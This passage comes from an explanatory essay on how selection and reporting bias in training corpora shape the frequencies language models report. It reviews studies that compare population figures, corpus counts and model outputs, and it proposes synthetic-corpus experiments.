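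Real models are limited in size and only approximate this ideal. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that minimising the loss of a recurrent neural network of suitably chosen size produces text that is nearly indistinguishable from the training text by any test of limited complexity that examines a fixed number of tokens at a time. Checking how often the short reports on funded firms end in success is such a test, and a model that generated successes only 20% of the time would fail it.

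The guarantee assumes that training finds the minimum. It also averages over all positions in the text, so a model can satisfy it while making large errors in rare sentences. Some text is too hard for any model of limited size to predict. Cao and Vempala's example is a sentence that ends with the prime factors of a very large number.

### Two populations with the same loss

The introduction described two populations that produce the same firms corpus. In the first, 20% of funded firms succeed, and writers are ten times as likely to cover a success as a failure. In the second, 71.4% of funded firms succeed, and writers cover 11.75% of all firms regardless of outcome. If the writers also use the same words, the two populations produce the same distribution of documents. No amount of training on those documents can then reveal which population is real:

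1. A predictor's expected loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to documents and on how frequent those documents are.
2. Each document is equally frequent in both cases, so every predictor has the same expected loss in both. A predictor that represents a 20% success rate and a tenfold preference for successes does exactly as well as one that represents a 71.4% success rate and no preference.
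3. A training procedure that uses only the documents is therefore equally likely to produce any given model in both cases.
4. The answers such a model gives about funded firms have the same distribution in both cases, so they cannot be reliably correct in both.

This extends Bareinboim and colleagues' Lemma 1 from formulas to trained models. The choice between the two explanations depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model's design and training method to favour some predictors over others that fit the data equally well. This bias works the same way in both populations, so it cannot show which one is real, though it may happen to favour the right kind of explanation.

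A preference for simple explanations could even favour the wrong one. The second population, in which 71.4% of funded firms succeed, is the simpler explanation in that it needs only one coverage rate (11.75%), while the first needs two (50% and 5%).

Further training with human feedback does not avoid the problem by itself. If the people who rate the model's answers have seen a bankruptcy register, their ratings add data that would differ between the two populations, and the model could learn from the difference. If the raters know only what the articles report, the argument applies to the articles and ratings together.

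### What tables, editorial rules and complaints can add

The argument holds only if the two populations produce the same documents, but real corpora contain much more than reports on single firms. A statistical office may publish the overall success rate, an editor may explain which stories the paper runs, and a reader may complain that nobody writes about failures. These documents would differ between the two populations. A predictor could then reduce its loss by representing both the firms and the writers' habits. Hubinger and colleagues expect a good predictor to do this in their "camera" account.

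How much this helps depends on what the extra documents contain. The next table shows the effect of adding one kind of document at a time to the firms corpus. It assumes that coverage depends only on success, and that the predictor can determine this.

| Added document | First population | Second population | What becomes recoverable for funded firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official table of the overall success rate | 15% | 63.8% | The success rate |
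| Editors' figures on coverage | 50% of successes, 5% of failures | 11.75% of both | The success rate |
| Complaint that the press neglects failures | Present | Absent | Only that the success rate is below 71.4% |

The reply therefore works for a statistic exactly when every combination of population and recording process that could have produced the whole corpus, including the tables and rules, gives that statistic the same value. Without the assumption about coverage, the official table would leave a range of possible success rates for funded firms, as in the earlier calculation of bounds. A complaint helps only if its presence depends on how writers actually behave. If people complained equally often in both populations, complaints would rule out neither.

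Nothing in the table corrects for firms missing from both the articles and the official figures. If coverage depends only on success, the odds ratio of 2.25 needs no correction, because it is the same in both populations.

Even when a statistic is recoverable, a predictor may gain very little from working it out. Suppose that one document in 10,000 states the overall success rate, and that a predictor treats all whole percentages from 1 to 100 as equally likely. Its loss on that number is 4.6. Inferring the number from the rest of the corpus would remove nearly all of this loss, but that reduces the average loss per document by only about 0.0005. Predicting 71.4% instead of 20% reduces the loss by 0.62 per report about a funded firm. A predictor can also memorise the official table without connecting it to the articles.

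Hubinger and colleagues expect diminishing returns of this kind. They suggest a model will probably represent the immediate surroundings of a text's author in more detail than distant parts of the world. Firms that nobody wrote about are distant from most authors.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested directly whether models take account of where text comes from, by measuring how much they changed their answers after reading claims from different sources. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability, compared with 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable sources.

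In one version of the test, the models first rated each source's reliability. The size of the change then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.089 with the independent measure of reliability. The models were therefore using their judgements of the sources, but those judgements were poor. This test used claims in a prompt rather than training data, so training itself may still give reliable sources more influence. But the result suggests that a model might try to correct for writers' habits and get the habits wrong.

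### Three readings of a model

There are three ways to get a success rate for funded firms out of a language model:

- The *sampled frequency* comes from having the model write many articles about funded firms and counting how many of the firms succeed.
- The *answer-token probability* comes from asking whether a funded firm succeeded and reading the probability that the model gives to the token "yes".
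- The *stated figure* is the number the model gives when asked what percentage of funded firms succeed.

The first two agree if the prompt is the same, every answer is a single token and the software samples from the model's probabilities without altering them. They can differ when one answer has several wordings. A model may divide its probability among "yes", "it did" and "the firm succeeded", so the probability of "yes" alone would be too low.

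A list of simulated answers is an intermediate case. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a method that prompts a model for 30 answers in one response. Each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones, so the answers are not independent draws, and the list may work more like a stated figure.

The amount of computation needed also affects the choice of method. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model where travellers from Indianapolis would fly. Calculating probabilities for 300 airports would have taken between 300 and 900 runs of the model, because an airport's name can be several tokens long. Asking for one destination at a time produced two different airports in 300 requests, while a single request for the whole distribution produced 35. The comparison used this stated distribution as the standard, so it does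 not show that the longer list is more accurate.

### Why a token probability is not an event probability

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers should not read token probabilities as the probabilities of events. They distinguish three distributions that people often treat as one: how a text would continue, what the best response to a question would be, and how often events happen.

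If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model's probability for "heads" does not have to be 70%. When the model continues a story about the coin, its probabilities depend on how people write about coin tosses, and models tend to favour heads even for fair coins. When someone asks the model to guess the next toss, always answering "heads" is the most accurate strategy and is right 70% of the time. Answering "heads" in 70% of cases would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a model trained to give accurate answers should give "heads" a probability near 100%.

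The same applies to the firms. A model that represents the true success rate of 20% should answer "no" whenever someone asks whether a funded firm succeeded, so its probability of "yes" would be close to 0%. For a model that represents the corpus rate of 71.4%, that probability would be close to 100%. In both cases, the token probability is close to neither rate.

According to Wagner and Abend, the probability of an answer matches the probability of an event only if the model's estimate is correct and the model gives each answer in proportion to that estimate. Training for accuracy works against the second condition. Studies often find that models are overconfident, because the probability of the chosen answer is higher than the rate at which such answers are correct. Wagner and Abend see this as the expected result of training for good answers, not a failure of calibration.

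They propose asking the model for the probability itself, which they call *second-order prediction*. Training for accuracy then doesn't reward exaggeration, because the accurate answer to "How likely is heads?" is 70%. They make a similar argument about questions on which people disagree. If 10% of people believe that the Earth is flat, a model that samples from people's opinions will assert it in one conversation out of ten. If the model instead describes those opinions, it can report that 10% of people hold the belief without endorsing it.

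Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better than estimates based on token probabilities. They attribute the poor calibration to gaps in a model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training could fix, and see no fundamental obstacle. But one exists when the corpus cannot determine a statistic, because different populations can produce the same documents. Stating a figure avoids the distortion of choosing a single best answer, but it doesn't help distinguish those populations. If the model has learned that 71.4% of funded firms succeed, it can state that figure accurately and still be wrong about the population.

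Wagner and Abend's argument also allows that token probabilities can estimate real-world frequencies in special cases. If a corpus lists the result of every match in a football league, the probability of each result in a new entry could be a good estimate of how often it occurs. They point out that this requires complete and faithful reports, which few subjects have.

### Experiments on stated and sampled distributions

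Experiments confirm that the readings can differ greatly. Most measure error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes. Estimating a success rate of 71.4% when the truth is 20% gives a distance of 0.514.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explicit probabilities and asked it to draw one outcome at a time. When they specified 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in all 200 attempts. Reversing the percentages made it answer B. Across five tasks, eight prompts for single draws gave average distances from the target distribution of between 0.43 and 0.52. Two prompts asked the model to describe the distribution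 instead, one as a list of examples and the other as probabilities, and each gave an average distance of 0.03.

Raising the software's *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more common, could not fix this. For some tasks, the model gave one answer such a high probability that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2.

These tasks show that the model could repeat a distribution from its prompt, which requires no knowledge of any population. Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test with 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people with specified characteristics, and separately stated the distribution of answers in a single response. The average distance from the real survey was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the stated distributions.

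Giving the simulated people the characteristics of actual respondents did not help. In a test repeated 50 times, 57% of the pairings of a simulated person with a question produced the same answer every time. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were worst, they were more accurate than the simulated answers, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Varying the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced the error of the simulated answers from 0.46 to 0.36.

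Small models may fail at both tasks. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a model with 1.5 billion parameters that a coin had a 0.5% chance of landing heads, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. It could correctly name the type and parameters of most of the kinds of distribution they tested, but when it wrote out the individual probabilities, the median distance was 0.71. A model that names a distribution correctly may therefore still state the wrong probabilities.

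Arabi and colleagues reduced the sampling error with further training. The model generated 64 answers at a time and received a reward for outcomes that appeared less often than the target distribution required. The probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4.1%. Because someone has to supply the target distribution, this training can teach a model to sample from a known success rate but not to discover an unknown one.

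Newer models show the same general pattern. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with people's in economic games and personality surveys. It used *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. A lower distance means a closer match, and the scale differs between rows of the table.

| Task | Claude Opus 5, simulated | Claude Opus 5, stated | Centaur-70B, simulated | Centaur-70B, stated |
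|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in economic games | 26.7 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 32.3 |
| Survey answer, given demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Survey answer, given the person's other answers | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Age, given personality scores | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 15.7 |

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did better on seven of the nine tasks when it stated the distribution than when it simulated people. Its simulated people's answers had, on average, only 53% of the spread of human answers. Centaur-70B, trained on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the spread but was poor at stating distributions. Whether stating the distribution works better therefore depends on the model's training.

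### Base models and post-trained models

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant using examples of good answers and ratings or other rewards. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on simple sampling tasks. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen.

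OLMo-2's developers released the model after each stage of training, and the distance rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone does not explain the rise, because a version of Qwen trained further on computer code, but not on instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's.

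*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models either answered in their own words as survey participants or stated the distribution of answers. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results for Americans as a whole and six subgroups.

| Models | Simulated, base | Simulated, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
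|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at simulating participants in all three pairs, while post-trained models were better at stating the distribution in two. The base models' simulations shrank the differences between subgroups to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models' simulations about doubled them.

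Treating all four options as equally common gives a distance of 0.271. The base models' simulated answers had an average distance only slightly below this, and neither 7B model did better than it when stating the distribution. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on stated distributions, reached 0.142.

The base and post-trained models in this comparison also received different prompts, which might explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and varying how much of post-training's change to the model's parameters they applied. The sampling error increased as they applied more of the change, so the different prompts cannot explain the whole gap.

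A model's good results on opinion surveys are weak evidence of how well it handles outcome-dependent recording. Pew publishes its survey results, so the model may have learned some of the distributions from tables rather than inferring them from what individual people wrote.

### Combining many comments into a distribution

A model that uses scattered reports as evidence about a population must at least be able to add them up. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with a benchmark called Text2DistBench. The benchmark uses YouTube comments on 20 films and songs that appeared after the tested models' training data ended. For each film or song, a model read 50 comments and answered questions about how many were positive or negative and which topics they discussed.

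Three language models labelled each comment, and the correct answers came from the majority labels. One of the three, Grok-4-Fast, was also among the models tested. The labels agreed with human judgements 95% of the time. In the table, the score for estimated percentages is 1 minus the total variation distance, so higher is better.

| Model | One attribute (e.g. sentiment) | One attribute given the other | Both attributes together | Average |
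|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.930 | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.805 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.619 | 0.689 |
| Equal percentages for every option | 0.651 | 0.594 | 0.485 | 0.577 |

Models from 2025 could combine information from 50 short texts fairly well, although ranking the options was sometimes harder. GPT-5.1 identified the second most common combination of topic and sentiment only 56% of the time. Raising its reasoning effort to medium improved its results, but raising it further helped little.

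The models also did better than chance when given only basic information about a film or song, such as its cast and plot. Some of their accuracy with the comments may therefore have come from prior expectations, but adding the comments did improve the results.

The benchmark treats the comments as the whole population. People who loved or hated a film may be more likely to comment than people who found it ordinary, and a model that corrected for this would lose points. Under the same scoring, the correct answer in the firms example would be 71.4%. The benchmark also puts all the comments in one prompt, but a model learning about firms during training has to combine articles scattered across the corpus.

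### Which reading suits which question

The right interpretation depends on whether the question is about the text, the model's answers or the population. The next table gives the values to expect for funded firms when the corpus has one short report per firm.

| Question | Suitable reading | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| How often do reports on funded firms describe a success? | Sampled frequency from a base model | About 71.4% |
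| What will an assistant answer when asked whether a funded firm succeeded? | Answer-token probability from the post-trained model | Near 0% or 100% |
| How often do funded firms succeed? | Stated figure from a post-trained model | 20% if the model has corrected for coverage, or 71.4% if it has not |

For the first question, the prompt should look like the beginning of an ordinary report, because a direct question would produce the kind of text that follows questions in the corpus. For the second, the tester should use the same wording and settings as the people who will use the assistant, because these can change its answer.

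Simulating a varied group of people is a separate task. Base models usually preserve more variety, but their answers still need checking against a real survey.

An answer of 20% to the third question would be correct, but it would not show how the model arrived at it. The model might have combined the articles with information about coverage, repeated a published table, or learned that people often describe startups as likely to fail. Only the first method would give a reason to expect a correct figure for a population that nobody has described.

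## Testing whether a model reports the population or the corpus

To test whether a model's answer reflects the population or the corpus, a researcher needs three figures for the same quantity: its value in the population, its frequency in the model's training documents, and the model's answer. The success rate of funded firms is 20% in the population and 71.4% in the corpus. A model that answers 70% is probably repeating the corpus, while one that answers 20% has either corrected for coverage or got the right figure some other way.

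Most studies have data on only two of the three: the population, the corpus and the model. If a researcher has no corpus data, they can see that a model's answer of 45% is 25 points too high, but not why. The model may have half-corrected a corpus figure of 71.4%, copied a corpus figure of 45%, or guessed. Comparing the model with the corpus alone shows whether the two agree, but not whether they match the population. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares causes of death in films with American mortality statistics, without testing a model, and finds that films strongly overrepresent suicide.

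With all three numbers, a researcher can measure how much of the writers' preference remains in the answer. If r is the odds in the corpus divided by the odds in the population, then

log odds in the model's answer = log odds in the population + c × log r

A model that reports the population has c = 0, and one that reports the corpus has c = 1. For funded firms, r is 10, so an answer of 45% gives c of about 0.51.

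The test needs a quantity whose population and corpus values differ, because otherwise the answer can't show which one the model is reporting. It also helps to ask about a quantity that is the same in both, such as the funded share of successful firms, which is 66.7%. A model that has learned the corpus well should get this right even if it gets the success rate wrong. If it answers 40%, something other than selection is distorting its answers.

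### Population surveys without a corpus figure

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compares models with ten large American datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use, education and crime. In 75 of its 169 tasks the question gives one characteristic, such as a person's age, and in the other 94 it gives two to five.

They asked the model about a single person, such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They also asked for the probability directly, which the model chose from a list of ranges.

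For each task, they added up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the survey's, weighting each group by its size. They converted this distance, D, into a score:

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(naive guess), 0)

The naive guess gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, the formula can instead assume that the more common outcome always happens, if that is closer to the truth. A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

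| | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score, question about a person | 22 | 17 |
| Best average score, question about a probability | 41 | 33 |

These are the best averages among models with public parameters. Plečko and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the tasks with several characteristics. Both did better than the public models, but a baseline that gave the overall average for every group scored 46 on the same tasks. Every model would have scored close to zero if the scale were set so that this baseline scored zero.

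Low scores like these do not show that selection is the cause, because the study has no corpus figures. It is also hard to tell from a score what kind of error a model made. For the firms, always predicting failure is the better of the two naive guesses, with a D of 0.30, and it scores 0. A model that repeats the corpus rates of 71.4% and 52.6% has a D of 0.94 and also scores 0, although its error is in the opposite direction. Answering 15% for both groups scores 67.

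Several results suggest that problems other than selection in the text contribute to the low scores. Asking for a probability instead of an answer about one person nearly doubled the scores, although the training data were the same. Further training on samples from the surveys themselves helped only a little, even though those samples lack the selection found in ordinary text. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 tasks, and letting it search the web did not raise its score on any of them.

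GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the newest models in the study, date from April 2025. Later models may do better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the Pew opinion questions, but results on those questions are a poor guide to performance on tasks about health or crime.

### Pronouns that change with the date

An early study of selection in language models started from a causal graph. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, examined BERT and RoBERTa, two models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. In her graph, a person's gender and the date or place in which they live both affect their access to resources, and access affects whether they end up in a source such as Wikipedia:

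date or place → access ← gender, and access → S

Access is a collider of gender and date, and S is its descendant. Gender and date can therefore be associated among people in Wikipedia even though boys and girls are about equally common at every date.

McMilin hid the pronoun in sentences such as "[someone] was a teenager, in 1953" and recorded the probabilities that the models gave to male and female words. She combined two sentence patterns, five forms of the verb "to be" and six stages of life to make 60 sentences for each year. The models gave more probability to female pronouns as the year moved from 1801 to 2001. She found a similar trend across 20 countries ordered by an international ranking of gender equality. The effect was not clearly stronger or weaker in larger versions of the models.

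She also used Bareinboim and colleagues' Theorem 1 to argue that the population figure cannot be recovered. Y is the missing pronoun and X is the rest of the sentence. Gender affects both the pronoun and access, and X does not indicate gender, so the path Y ← gender → access → S stays open and the theorem's test for recoverability fails.

McMilin measured only one of the three numbers, the model's. She assumed the population figure, which is reasonable for sentences about children and young adults, and did not count pronouns in the models' training data. That count matters because the graph does not guarantee a drift. If biographers were always ten times as likely to cover a man as a woman, women would make up 9% of biographies at every date. For the share to rise to 25%, the ratio would have to fall to three to one. A count of biographies by year of birth could test McMilin's assumption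 that access became more equal over time.

Older writers often used "he" for a person of unknown sex, so the drift could partly reflect grammar rather than who got into the record. Counting named people as well as pronouns could help separate the two. The models also became more likely to predict both male and female pronouns after 2000, so the female share of gendered words is a better measure than the raw probability of "she".

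The best evidence against such explanations comes from an earlier paper, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022). It replaced dates with the names of Reddit forums, ordered by the share of their commenters who were women. RoBERTa's training data included pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not. The association between forum and pronoun was a tenth to a fifth as strong in BERT as in RoBERTa. Both models received the same sentences, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference.

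This comparison is weaker than an experiment, because RoBERTa's training differed from BERT's in other ways too. Some forums also cover subjects that interest one sex more than the other, and each point averaged only 18 sentences. McMilin called for more robust testing.

The models could have predicted well even if selection caused all of the drift, because "he" is the better guess if texts about 1801 mostly describe men. But it would be wrong to treat that guess as describing everyone alive in 1801.

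### Disease rates and the groups that patients belong to

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, collected all three kinds of number. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in The Pile, a public collection of English text. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile, so the counts describe the models' own training text. For 15 of the diseases, they took the prevalence in different groups from official American statistics.

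One study measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as one saying that patients with a disease are usually members of a certain group. It ranked the groups for each disease and compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The models' rankings had a tau near zero with real prevalence. They usually matched the rankings from the corpus, The Pile, more closely, especially for men and women, but this match was also weak. For race and ethnicity, even the top-ranked group often differed between the model and the corpus.

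However, prevalence is the share of a group that has the disease, P(disease | group), whereas the sentences are about which group most patients belong to, P(group | disease). Suppose one group makes up 60% of the population and 5% of its members have a disease, while another makes up 2% and 10% of its members have it. The smaller group has twice the prevalence, but the larger one has 15 times as many patients. A model that had learned both facts would assign a higher probability to patients "usually" being from the larger group, and *Cross-Care* would count this as a disagreement with reality.

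This problem probably affects many of the comparisons by race and ethnicity. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases in The Pile, while Indigenous people, a much smaller group, often had the highest prevalence. Multiplying each prevalence by the group's size would give the right comparison. The comparison of men and women mostly avoids the problem because they are similar in number, so it is better evidence that the models followed the corpus more than the population.

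The corpus counts are imprecise too. The software counted any nearby use of a group's name, so "white blood cells" could count as a mention of White people. Such errors may partly explain why the models agree only weakly with The Pile.

### Colours and occupations

In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked people how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with phrase counts and with older language models. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because writers expect readers to know the usual colour. The models' colours had an average correlation of 0.63 with the phrase counts and between 0.40 and 0.43 with people's ratings.

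All three numbers concern colours of the same objects, but the phrase counts come from Google's books rather than the models' training data. The best RoBERTa model agreed with people slightly better than the counts did, with a rank correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.42 for objects with one typical colour. RoBERTa might have partly corrected for what writers leave out, or its training text might have described colours more accurately than Google's books. The researchers also used whichever wording best matched people's ratings for each object, which made the models look more accurate.

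*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a full test. It compares the share of women in 220 occupations across American labour statistics, the training corpus Dolma and the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma. For the corpus, the researchers took up to 100,000 documents per occupation and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. For the output, they generated more than three million texts from neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]".

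Women were underrepresented in Dolma relative to the workforce. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's output followed the corpus closely but contained even fewer women, so it matched the workforce less well than the corpus did. Changing the prompts and the sampling settings made little difference.

The claim that the model exaggerated the corpus's gender imbalance is less secure than the claim that it followed it, because Thaler and colleagues counted words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, keeping only texts whose gendered words all belonged to one sex. This difference in counting can lower the female share by itself. If 30% of gendered words were female and each text contained two of them chosen independently, 9% of texts would have only female words and 49% only male ones, so the female share of the texts kept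 would be 15.5%. The effect would be smaller in real texts, because they usually describe one person and their words are therefore not independent.

The current workforce may also be the wrong population to compare with some of the documents. Dolma contains text about earlier decades, when fewer women worked in many of these occupations. Even an accurate record of every worker in 1950 would differ from current labour statistics. Part of the gap between the corpus and the current workforce may therefore come from changes in the workforce over time rather than from writers' choices.

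Post-training changed the result. The next table shows the difference between each model's female share and the corpus's, in percentage points, for two of the sectors.

| Sector | Base model | After training on example answers | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |

After training on example answers, the model portrayed women in proportions closer to those in the workforce, and after training on preferences it overrepresented them in most occupations. The first change may have occurred because the example answers were more balanced than Dolma, since 39% of their gendered words near occupations were female. Someone who tested only the version trained on example answers might reach the more complicated conclusion that the model had inferred how Dolma was selected.

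Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at four stages of training. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without mentioning gender in the prompt, and compared the results with American labour statistics for 2025. Another model identified the main character's gender in each of 9,600 stories. On stories whose prompts did state a gender, it was right 90.5% of the time.

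The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If 30% of the base model's stories about an occupation had a female character, these ratios would give shares of 50%, 54% and 57%. The margins of error of the three ratios overlap widely, so the evidence that post-training increased the share is stronger than the evidence that each stage added to it. The base model was given a different prompt from the later models, which could explain part of the first increase.

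Occupational stereotypes persisted after these changes. The model was still least likely to choose women as carpenters and mechanics, but it chose women more often than their share of the workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the example answers. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones overall, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Neither figure accounts for the increase. The researchers did not count the much larger pretraining corpus, so the study has population and model figures for the base model but no corpus figure. That figure would be especially useful because the base model already chose women more often than the labour statistics would suggest, whereas the older OLMo model chose them less often. The two studies used different prompts, and without a corpus count it is impossible to tell whether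 the prompts or the training data caused the difference.

### Whether scale overcomes reporting bias

In the examples so far, models learn a wrong frequency. A corpus may also contain so few instances of something that a model does not learn to recognise it. Kamath and colleagues tested this for spatial relations, counts, negations and the order of events, which people rarely put in image captions.

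The tests covered 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The versions varied in size and amount of training data. The next table gives the range of accuracy for five model sizes, from smallest to largest.

| Skill | Accuracy of CLIP models | Accuracy of random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 12–13% | 25% |
| Counting | 43–64% | 11% |
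| Order of events | 52–59% | 50% |

Larger models trained on more captions improved at counting, which appeared in the captions more often than negation, spatial relations or the order of events. They improved very little at negation and not at all at the other two. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help either, so the omissions are not unique to English speakers.

Changing what people wrote was more effective than adding captions. In an experiment with 100 images, ordinary instructions produced two captions that contained a negation and two that mentioned the order of events. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked for negations and event order, the counts rose to 52 and 44. They also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on 26,000 examples. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the usual mix, and to 54.4% when 39% of the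 examples involved counting.

This last comparison has an advantage over most studies of occupations or diseases because the researchers changed the data themselves and kept the number of examples the same. But it measures a skill, not whether a model can correctly report how often objects appear to the left of others, so it provides no population frequency to compare with the corpus and the model.

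The conclusion about scale also applies mainly to models that learn from ordinary captions. Some commercial models from 2024 did much better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% of the spatial questions right, and OpenAI's o1 got 97% of the questions about the order of events. The best score on negation, however, was only 65%. The developers have not published the training data, so it is unclear whether scale, different data or some other change was responsible.

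### Experiments with a known recording rule

With real text, a researcher has to estimate both the population and the recording process. In a synthetic corpus, the researcher chooses both, and so knows the right answer exactly.

The closest existing experiment tested the effect of errors in a corpus rather than missing documents. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems with known shares of right and wrong answers. When half of the answers were wrong in random ways, most of the models somewhat preferred the right ones. When the wrong answers all followed one coherent false rule, this preference disappeared and the models favored whichever kind of answer was more common. They preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the answers were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

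A selected corpus resembles the coherent case. Every article about a funded firm can be true and consistent with the others, so nothing in the articles shows that their success rate is wrong. The analogy is imperfect because a false rule conflicts with correct answers elsewhere in the corpus, whereas unrecorded failures leave no text to contradict the success rate. The models were also tiny by current standards.

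A direct test would be to train models on articles about the invented firms, varying only the recording rule and the information given about it. In the design below, the editors state in every corpus that funding does not affect their choices.

| Training documents | True success rate, funded firms | Answer from the articles alone | Answer from all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on every firm | 20% | 20% | 20% |
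| Articles on half of successes and 5% of failures | 20% | 71.4% | Undetermined |
| The same, plus editors' figures giving those coverage rates | 20% | 71.4% | 20% |
| The same articles, plus editors' figures of 11.75% for both outcomes | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| The same articles, plus an official success rate of 15% for all firms | 20% | 71.4% | 20% |

The first corpus, whose articles cover every firm, is a test of whether the model can learn a frequency at all. If the model cannot report 20% there, its errors on the other corpora may be unrelated to selection.

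The corpora with editors' figures contain identical articles, so a model that answers 20% for one and 71.4% for the other must have used the figures. If it answers 20% for both, it may only have learned to discount success stories. The corpus with the official rate distinguishes inference from repetition, because a model that only repeats the table will answer 15%.

The researcher should either train the models from scratch or set the articles in an invented country with unfamiliar industries, so that earlier training can't supply the answers. Each corpus needs several training runs, since chance differences between runs could otherwise look like effects of the documents. The researcher should also vary how many documents contain the editors' figures. As calculated earlier, a rare document has little effect on the loss, so a model may learn to use a coverage rate that appears a thousand times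 but not one that appears once.

### Testing a model trained on real text

The same test works for existing models if their training data are open. The researcher chooses many quantities, obtains population figures from registers or representative surveys, and counts the corresponding outcomes in the model's corpus. The corpus count should use the same unit as the model's output. If the model generates articles in the test, the corpus figure should be a share of articles, even though the population figure is a share of firms.

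Substituting another corpus is risky. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted how often 747 sentences from novels appear in The Pile and in the OLMo models' corpus. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo corpus and ten times in The Pile, while a sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in the OLMo corpus and fourteen times in The Pile.

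The population figure is the same for every model, so if two models' answers differ in the same direction as their corpora across many quantities, this is evidence that the corpora are responsible. McMilin's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa uses the same idea. According to the paper on novels, two families of models may also differ for reasons unrelated to the number of copies, so the researcher should compare several models from each.

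**Sampling and learning errors.** Sampling settings can make a model's output differ from its corpus. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) divides the frequency of a feature in a model's output by its frequency in a training corpus, and treats a difference of more than 10% as significant. It uses 1,000 outputs per model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes common words more common. If a single word states whether a firm succeeded, a model that has learned the corpus success rate of 71.4% perfectly will produce successes 78.7% of the time at this temperature. The ratio is 1.10, so the temperature alone would bring the model to the threshold. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this.

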